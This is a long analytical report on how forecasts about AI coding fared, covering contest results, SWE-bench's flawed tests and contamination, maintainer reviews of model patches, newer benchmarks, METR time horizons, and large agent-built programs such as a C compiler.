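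### What contest skill shows about other programming

To win these contests, a system has to turn an unfamiliar description into a new and efficient algorithm, then handle every edge case correctly. That is hard to explain as joining familiar blocks of code, at least if the blocks are large. Mirzayanov, and probably most programmers, also considered this part of programming difficult.

Contests leave out most other parts of programming work. The problem statement is complete, the program is short and stands alone, a judge gives a verdict within moments, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. Shore wrote in 2022 that algorithms and mathematics were a very small part of programming work. In *Understanding the limits of AI coding* (February 2023), the computer scientist James Hendler similarly distinguished small problems like those set for students from applications with millions of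 lines. Aaronson, though enthusiastic, agreed with one of his readers that working out what a customer wants would probably be harder for AI.

Training aimed at contests can also raise contest scores without making a model a better programmer in general. Ficek and colleagues trained a small Nvidia model on more than a million worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, and then used reinforcement learning. Its first-attempt score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 69.5%. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of programming. This objection applies less to OpenAI's 2025 results, which came from general models, but even those results cannot show how well a model would navigate someone else's code.

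Feedback on submissions also matters. On the 2025 IOI problems, the general version of Nvidia's large model averaged 343.9 points after its first ten submissions per problem, well short of gold, and 502.0 after fifty. Human contestants get the same feedback, so the model had no unfair advantage. But Davis's point about AlphaCode's reliance on examples still partly applies, because much of the later system's success also came from having an outside check on its answers, which a programmer at a company often lacks.

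### Verdicts on the contest claims

The Codeforces commenter's forecast for this century had failed by 2026, when OpenAI's system finished ahead of all 12 AtCoder finalists, who were among the best competitors in the world.

Davis predicted an exponential barrier, estimating that AlphaCode would need 10^60 samples to write a 200-line program. That estimate holds so far, since nobody has shown AlphaCode writing programs of that length. But it failed as a forecast about AlphaCode's successors, which needed far fewer samples for harder problems. By 2026, coding agents could easily write 200-line programs.

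This report does not score Horace He's test of GPT-4 or the models' score of zero on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems as forecasts, because both were accurate measurements of the models of their day. Some readers took the GPT-4 result to mean that language models would solve only contest problems they had already seen. That forecast had failed by 2025, when OpenAI's systems reached gold level at the IOI and solved every problem at the ICPC finals.

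Mirzayanov doubted the abilities of AI at the time, and he withdrew that doubt as soon as he saw the results. Shore and Hendler were commenting on how contests differ from ordinary software work, so no contest result can refute what they said.

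## Could models resolve real repository issues?

Issue trackers are full of work that programming contests leave out. An issue is a message that someone files with a software project, usually a bug report or feature request. On GitHub, a programmer answers it with a pull request, which proposes a change to the code, and one of the maintainers responsible for the project's code decides whether to merge the change.

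Unlike a HumanEval problem, an issue may describe only a symptom, such as an invoice that shows the wrong total. The programmer has to find the cause, perhaps in one of several thousand files, and fix it without breaking other code that relies on the old behaviour. Two distant pieces of code may have to change together even though neither refers to the other. The fix should also follow the project's conventions, because other people will read and maintain it.

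### Doubts about models and old code

The essay *English is a terrible programming language* used maintaining old code as its main example. It described programming as joining an organisation with hundreds of thousands of lines of old code, then repeatedly finding and fixing the handful that cause the most urgent bug. The author could imagine a model that would "identify bugs and write fixes that keep existing conventions" but said it might be "a long way off". Elsewhere the author was more definite, writing that "Deep learning AIs will never really be able to move beyond boilerplate". Boilerplate is routine code that recurs from project to project, and the author thought deep learning could pick up only recurring patterns. One reader agreed that ChatGPT was bad at finding bugs in existing code, but replied that an agent taking many steps could read through the code and search for them.

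An article about ChatGPT from the technical publisher O'Reilly predicted tools that would let a model explore a large codebase and perhaps help with debugging, but noted that "they don't exist yet". O'Reilly's *The Real Problem with Software Development*, however, pointed out that even a model able to take in 100,000 tokens could not hold a moderately sized business program, and asked whether a language model could manage all the specifications and constraints behind one.

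At Welsh's figure of ten tokens a line, a project of 438,000 lines comes to about 4.4 million tokens, which was indeed 44 times what a model could read at once. But human programmers don't hold a whole project in their heads either. They search for the relevant parts, and in principle a model could do the same.

### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test whether models could resolve real repository issues. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after the fix, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, in projects averaging 438,000 lines of code.

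For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The scoring software applies the patch and runs hidden tests. A patch succeeds only if every test passes, including the tests that check whether existing features still work (a median of 51 per task).

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the report, Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Two classes, one for plain ASCII names and one for Unicode names, checked each name against this pattern:

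`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The pattern allows letters, digits and a few symbols between the start of the name (`^`) and the end (`$`). In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so "alice" followed by a line break gets through. The programmer has to find the file that contains the two classes and replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. The human fix, which Django's maintainers merged, changed both classes. A model that changed only one would leave the fault in the other. A test that submits a name ending in a line break fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and tests with ordinary names have to pass on both.

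Most tasks need more than two changed lines. The human fixes average 33 lines in 1.7 files, and the fault often lies in how one piece of code relates to another. For example, in one issue from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, a section of a page ignored a formatting setting when the setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The human programmer had copied a neighbouring function, which checks the setting first. The model's version failed a test with the setting off.

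### The first scores

Claude 2, Anthropic's model of 2023, did best and resolved 1.96% of the tasks. ChatGPT resolved 0.17%.

The models could not search the code or run it. A standard search program picked files that shared words with the issue and pasted as many into the prompt as would fit. In almost half the tasks, a prompt with room for 27,000 tokens of code included none of the files changed in the human-written fix. Claude 2 did worse with more context, scoring 1.96% with 13,000 tokens and 1.22% with 50,000. It also had trouble with the patch format, and the scoring software could apply only 43% of its patches.

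Jimenez and colleagues then gave Claude 2 only the files that the human had edited, and its score rose to 4.8%. When they also hid most of the code that did not need changing, it rose to 5.9%. Poor search therefore explains part of the low score, but the model still failed 94% of the tasks even with this help. A skeptic could fairly conclude in October 2023 that current models couldn't do this work. However, Jimenez and colleagues described their set-up as a simple baseline and encouraged others to try agents.

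SWE-bench forecasters mostly asked how fast scores would rise. An early question on the prediction market Manifold, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, included thresholds as low as 4% and 8%. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced that its agent Devin had resolved 13.86%, which exceeded both. A second question, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, covered systems that are told which files to edit. The best such score was 4.8% when the question opened, and by September 2024 traders put the chance of reaching 40% by the end of the year at 46%. In a third Manifold question, *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, resolving half of the tasks was an uncertain target for a new generation of models.

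### From 2% to 81%

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported a top score of 20% on the full SWE-bench as of August 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), at 29.4% for the end of that year. Its forecasters' final median was 30.9%, but by then the forecast was easy because most of the year's results were already in.

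OpenAI had found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. It hired software engineers to check 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Most developers then reported scores on this cleaner and easier set. In July 2025 the best score was about 75% on Verified but 34% on the full benchmark, according to ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*. The often-cited rise from 2% to more than 80% therefore compares a score on the full benchmark with one on Verified. On the full benchmark, the best score still grew 17-fold in under two years.

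Agents account for much of the early gain, but they did not need to be elaborate. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team scored 65% on Verified with an agent of 100 lines of Python. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement since 2023 to large amounts of hand-written agent code. It does not refute Marcus's point that networks benefit from symbolic software, because the agent could also use ordinary programming tools.

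### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February.

Many of the remaining tasks had bad tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the human programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the model was given a description of only one.

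Those flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the leading systems could legitimately gain less than three points. The limit may have been lower, since OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 usually solved.

The scores also reflected contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce some human fixes or task descriptions in detail. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix with the right file and line numbers. Such knowledge can help a model pass a flawed task. Another Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after stating in its written reasoning that a later version of Django had a parameter of that name.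 OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from memorization, so the 80.9% figure is hard to correct.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks on which the best models had once scored 23.3%. Within eight months, the top score on its 731 public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken when agents did most of the checking, and 34.1% when human engineers did.

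Even the lower estimate of faulty tasks leaves only 72.6% sound, so a score of 80.3% must include some broken ones. This may be partly because some faults make tasks easier. Tests that require an unmentioned function name lower scores, but others raise them by checking so little that an incomplete fix passes. Weak tests of this kind were the problem that the human engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks.

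### The K Prize

One remedy for contamination is to test models on issues filed after the models are submitted. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, launched a contest that did this in December 2024. He offered up to $1 million for an open-source model that could solve 90% of such issues, according to *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (Albergotti, 2024). Competitors had to submit their systems by March 12, 2025, and the organisers then collected GitHub issues created after that date. Konwinski counted 616 teams in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025).

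The winner, an engineer from Brazil working alone, resolved 9 of 120 issues (7.5%) and received $50,000. Konwinski called the result a reality check for people who expected AI doctors and lawyers.

The K Prize showed that small open models were poor at resolving new issues in early 2025, but not how much of a leading model's score on SWE-bench Verified was due to contamination. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the leading commercial models, and Konwinski himself told reporters that the big labs' best systems would have produced different results. Nor had anyone filtered the K Prize issues as carefully as the Verified ones. Skeptics could cite the large gap between the K Prize score and 75% on SWE-bench Verified as evidence of memorization, but the two tests differed in more than the age of their issues.

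Konwinski announced that he was working on a next phase, but no results from a second round appear to have followed, so the 7.5% figure still describes only the open models of early 2025.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that a patch can pass every test and still be unwelcome. They noticed that models wrote primitive Python, ignored helpful functions elsewhere in the project and solved only the stated problem with little regard for style, while the human fixes often prevented related problems as well.

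METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the benchmark's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and they did not know which patches came from people.

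Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR used this rate to measure how much reviewers disagree about acceptable code, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

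Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches fell short only on quality where the earlier model's would have failed the tests. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

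The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human patches had already been reviewed and revised, and a maintainer might have recognised a few of them, while the models got one attempt and no feedback. But METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. METR drew no conclusions about the limits of what agents can do, and thought better prompting would probably solve many of the problems. The patches were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions, so the study provides little evidence about large changes.

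Even so, it is strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues. METR had earlier found that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, and it thought the gap made that finding slightly less surprising.

### Harder benchmarks in late 2026

Several organisations have since built benchmarks from material that models are less likely to have seen or that demands more than passing tests.

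| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks from the history of real projects | 80.3% |
| Kotlin benchmark, November | Engineering tasks in one programming language | 75.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, October | Open-source tasks, graded by maintainers' criteria | 45.5% |
| Real-SWE, September | Ten tasks from private company code | 38.8% |

The makers of the programming language Kotlin list Claude Code with Opus 5.5 first, at an average of 84 cents and about nine minutes per task. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used code the company licensed from private businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The solutions are not on the public internet, so the best score, by Claude Fable 5.1, is better protected from contamination than scores on the other benchmarks. But it is imprecise, because there are only ten tasks, each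 worth ten points.

The level of detail in the instructions also affects what a benchmark score shows. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reproduces a 6,008-character request from SWE-bench Pro that names about 39 functions, variables and other pieces of code. Few people write bug reports like that. A high score on such tasks shows that models can follow detailed instructions in a large codebase, but not how well they handle vague ones.

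FrontierCode comes closest to addressing METR's question. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any of these requirements scores zero, and the rest earn credit for other qualities such as readability. The grading software runs ordinary tests, runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, and checks that the patch makes no unnecessary changes. Another language model judges style.

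One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings, replacing printing commands scattered through the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, but the patch failed because if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on all 150.

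Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* raised the standard again in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than the previous version's, and more of its criteria cover requirements the request doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in a second place, as in Django's two username classes. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The leading models are evidently much better than the rest at working out what a maintainer wants.

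These scores understate how often a patch would be good enough to merge. A patch that meets every requirement can still lose marks for style, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have met them all. The standard may also be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition kept finding cases that the merged code didn't handle. During one check, an agent found a security hole in a project's own fix, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

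Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in which qualities a benchmark rewards. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the results of the earlier version but takes them from Cognition, so the listing is not an independent test.

### Resolving an issue and satisfying a maintainer

The claim that models cannot resolve real issues has proved wrong. The flaws in SWE-bench make the exact scores doubtful, but they can't explain all of the improvement since 2023. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted dozens of AI patches without knowing where they came from. Agents also now solve a substantial share of tasks in private code that they could not have memorised.

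The essay's forecast that deep learning would never get beyond boilerplate failed for the same reason. Its author defined the rest of a program as the code specific to one project, and these patches change that kind of code. The essay's remark that automatic bug fixing might be "a long way off" is too vague to judge right or wrong. The technical publisher's prediction of tools for exploring large codebases came true.

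The claim that models can never produce patches that maintainers accept has also failed, since METR's maintainers accepted patches by models from 2024 and 2025. The weaker claim that models cannot do so reliably holds so far. The best system earns less than half of the available marks on FrontierCode 2.0, and in Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests after firms adopted agents.

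How far this falls short of human work is less certain. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches in METR's study, although earlier rounds of review had improved those patches. A fair comparison would give programmers new to a project the same one-line request, one attempt and no chance to ask questions, but neither METR nor Lu and colleagues ran that experiment.

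## Could models write large working programs?

The patches in METR's review were short. Many skeptics who accepted that a model could write a function or fix a bug still expected it to fail at long programs. A large program has thousands of parts, and a mistake in any one of them can stop the program from working.

### The argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave this argument a formula in talks in 2023. Suppose that each step of an answer goes fatally wrong with probability e, and that errors at different steps are independent. Then the chance that all n steps succeed is

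P = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun counted each token as a step and applied the argument to all long answers, including programs. He concluded that only a major redesign of the models would solve the problem.

Codex's results had roughly fit the formula. Its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each additional chained operation, which corresponds to an error rate e between one half and two thirds per operation. Davis's estimate for AlphaCode used the same exponential.

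The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody ever finds and repairs an error. A human programmer who left one fatal mistake in every hundred lines would almost never finish a working program of a thousand lines either. People manage because they compile, test and correct as they go. If tests lead to the repair of a share r of the errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With e still at 1% and r at 99%, a thousand steps succeed about 90% of the time. At 10,000 steps the figure is back down to 37%, so repair at a fixed rate raises the limit on length, here by a factor of 100, but does not remove it. The value of r depends on the model as well as the tests, because a test shows only that something is wrong and the model has to work out what, which GPT-4 did poorly in 2023.

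Testing the parts separately helps too. Suppose the thousand steps fall into ten modules of a hundred steps, each with its own reliable test. A model that gets a module right 37% of the time needs an average of 2.7 tries per module, or about 27 module-length tries in total. Without the separate tests, it would have to get all thousand steps right in one try, which would take about 23,000 tries at the whole program on average. Modules that work alone often fail together, so a real program would probably take more tries than the example suggests, but it shows why the work of writing a program need not grow exponentially with its length.

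### Agents with half-lives

An agent can test and repair its work, which leaves open how much its errors still compound over a long task. The best-known data come from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can run.

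Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simpler curve fitted about as well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which now acts like the half-life of a radioactive element. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an h of 59 minutes, so it should complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. The formula also predicts that its success rate should reach 80% on tasks of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15.

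This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens, and it fitted the performance of agents that could run their own code. Ord took it as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. A skeptic could have cited that evidence, but h was doubling every seven months, so the error rate was falling and no particular length was permanently out of reach. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that newer models adapted to mistakes far better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. The models still struggled in environments without clear feedback on whether they were succeeding.

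Ord later changed his mind about the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his February 2026 conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That would weaken the compounding argument, since an agent would become less likely to fail the further it got.

Zhao shows, however, that METR's curves can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant 50% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a constant 5% risk on the other half. It then completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Its apparent failure rate drops from 27.5% in the first hour to about 15% in the third, only because the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes.

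Repeated runs of the same task give more information. In METR's older data, Zhao found signs that the failure rate rises with task length for all five leading models he tested. In the newer data, those signs disappeared when he kept only the tasks with measured human times. He says a rising rate might mean that errors compound, or only that long tasks are harder for agents than one would expect from the human times.

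GPT-5's results fit badly with the picture of random slips, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR launches six runs per task. If every run were a coin flip, all six would have the same outcome on about 3% of the tasks, not two thirds. Success at a given length evidently depends in large part on the particular task, and more attempts do little for a model that lacks some skill the task requires.

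Controlled tests often show the pattern LeCun expected, with success falling exponentially as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports on 10,664 runs that varied the length of the same kinds of task. A constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then collapsed. The type of task mattered nearly as much as the model, so no single value of e describes one model across tasks, or language models in general.

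### Time horizons up to November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
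| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The growth is better established than any single figure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that this horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when only unpublished tasks counted, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public ones. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but researchers had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. By May METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and the harder tasks of November were meant to fix this.

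ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which models have since done too.

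Even people close to the data struggled to forecast progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure turned out to be close to her January guess, though METR obtained it on different tasks.

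A model's 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of task it can complete dependably. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Under Ord's constant-rate formula, it would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 23 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

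METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticizing the projections rather than METR's measurements, but gaps this large suggest that horizons on everyday work are far shorter. METR itself found weak results where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

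### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without its source

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes a human, and most of the tasks do not produce a large program. Epoch AI and METR built a benchmark, *MirrorCode*, that addresses program size directly. It consists of 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and cryptography. The model has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output as the original, without internet access or the original source code. Some of the tests are hidden from the model.

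MirrorCode also gives the model a realistic budget. Many coding benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10, even on work that would take a person weeks. A single run on one of MirrorCode's largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI gives the most detail about its result for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a little-used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect but does not count it as a complete solution.

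If every line of a 16,000-line program had a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody repaired, the chance that the program would work would be about 1 in 10^70. For the program to have an even chance of working, uncorrected errors would have to be rarer than one in 23,000 lines. No model makes so few errors on the first try, so nearly all of the reliability must come from testing and repair.

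The estimated 2 to 17 weeks of human work is also about 3 to 25 times the 27 hours that METR reported in November for newer models, assuming 40-hour weeks. One success does not contradict an average over many tasks. But MirrorCode is close to ideal for an agent, because the original program fully specifies what the new one should do.

Contamination is a more serious worry here than for a very recent contest, because the 22 programs that Epoch AI has released are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Memorisation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, though it may have helped. The leaderboard also requires models to write each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada, which can make copying harder. A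 model that remembered gotree's Go code would still have to rewrite it in Ada, which has comparatively little public code.

Models still fail on some of the programs in MirrorCode, even with three attempts at each task and up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The leaderboard has 30 tasks and leaves out the small programs.

### A compiler and an Ethereum client

Individual projects are weaker evidence than a benchmark because people publicise the ones that turn out well, but these projects do show what happens with larger programs.

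| | gotree copy | C compiler | ETH2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 16,000 lines in the original | 100,000 lines of Rust | 702,000 lines of Go |
| Time | 14 hours | two weeks | two weeks |
| Cost | $251 | just under $20,000 | not reported |
| Human part | none during the run | tests and the software that ran the agents | one developer directing agents |
| Reference | outputs of the original | test suites and an existing compiler | the live network, for current features |
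| Known defects | one failed test | missing parts, slow output, some failed tests | probably critical bugs and unfinished features |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch without internet access. An agent claimed a job by adding a small file to a shared folder, so that no two agents took the same one. When it finished, a new agent with no memory of the work replaced it and relied on notes left by earlier agents. The finished compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it can also compile the game Doom.

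The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate. Carlini let the agents decide what to work on, but he spent most of his effort on their tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added software that checked each change before it was added to the code.

The Linux kernel caused a different problem. It is one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, a mature compiler that people have developed for decades:

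1. His software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled those files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the software handed some of the remaining files back to GCC and tried again, to narrow down where the fault lay.

The agents could now work on different files. In terms of the compounding argument, using GCC replaced a single test of the whole program with many tests of its parts.

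The agents generated 140 million tokens. At Welsh's figure of ten tokens a line, the finished compiler contains about a million, so the agents produced about 140 tokens for every one in the final code. The rest must have been reasoning, commands, tests and code that later agents replaced.

The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but it cannot replace GCC. To start on ordinary PCs, Linux needs some old-style 16-bit code, which it limits to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces slower code than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features frequently broke things that had worked.

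That last difficulty suggests a better version of the argument from length. Suppose each repair introduces b new faults on average. Clearing one original fault then takes 1/(1 − b) repairs in total, which is 2 if b is one half and 10 if b is nine tenths. When b reaches 1, the work never ends. Each change can break more in a larger program, so b probably rises with size, and Opus 4.6 seems to have come close to its limit at about 100,000 lines. But the limit has risen with newer models. Carlini had tried the same project with each earlier model in the series. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

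Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) describes him as generally impressed and highlights his point that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI, while design and judgement matter more.

ETH2030 was larger but much less thoroughly checked. Ethereum is a network that keeps a shared record of transactions, and each participating computer verifies that record with a program called a client. A developer had bet Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, that one person using agents could build a client with the features planned for 2030. *702,000 Lines, 65 Roadmap Items, Two Weeks* reports that the resulting client covered 65 roadmap items and could synchronise with the live network.

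Buterin called it "quite an impressive experiment" and said that even a prototype of this scope had been far out of reach six months earlier. He also said that the prototype almost certainly had critical bugs, and probably some stubs where the AI had not attempted a full version of a feature. Nobody had yet written formal proposals for the planned features. He advised using half of the gain from AI to improve security instead of speed, by writing more tests and by checking several independent versions of the same component against one another.

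Synchronising with the live network is a meaningful test because the client has to agree with every other client about the existing record, but it covers only the rules in force today. The 2030 features, which were the point of the exercise, had no running network to compare with and no finished specification. The count of 702,000 lines is therefore very weak evidence of how much of the program works.

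### What an existing program contributes

In the cases with the best results, the agents had an existing program to imitate. Such a program shows what the new one should do in every situation, including those nobody thought to write down. Running it can also produce the correct output for any number of test inputs. If it is open source, its code may have been in the model's training data.

Paul Dix, who described the million-line translation, anticipated the objection that having an original to copy makes it unimpressive. In the passage Willison quotes, Dix replies that the program now runs on millions of developers' machines. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't handle length. A copy of a 16,000-line program has about as many places to go wrong as the original, and LeCun's formula also applies to programs that already exist. The original affects the formula only by making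 r, the share of errors that get repaired, unusually high.

The reply is weaker against the engineers' view. Mohammadi and colleagues had made an exception for variations on familiar products, and "Write a C compiler that is compatible with GCC" describes such a variation. The agents could settle nearly every decision by following what GCC does. Nobody has shown a program of comparable size that agents wrote for an unprecedented purpose and other people then found reliable. Of these cases, ETH2030 comes closest, but Buterin would not have trusted it.

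The need for a reference limits how widely these results apply, but it does not make them artificial. A human team asked to write a C compiler would also rely on GCC, and much commercial software copies something that already exists.

### Verdicts on length

Language models can write large programs, meaning programs with tens of thousands of lines that run and do most of what they should. The gotree copy, the compiler and Dix's program are each enough to refute the claim that they cannot.

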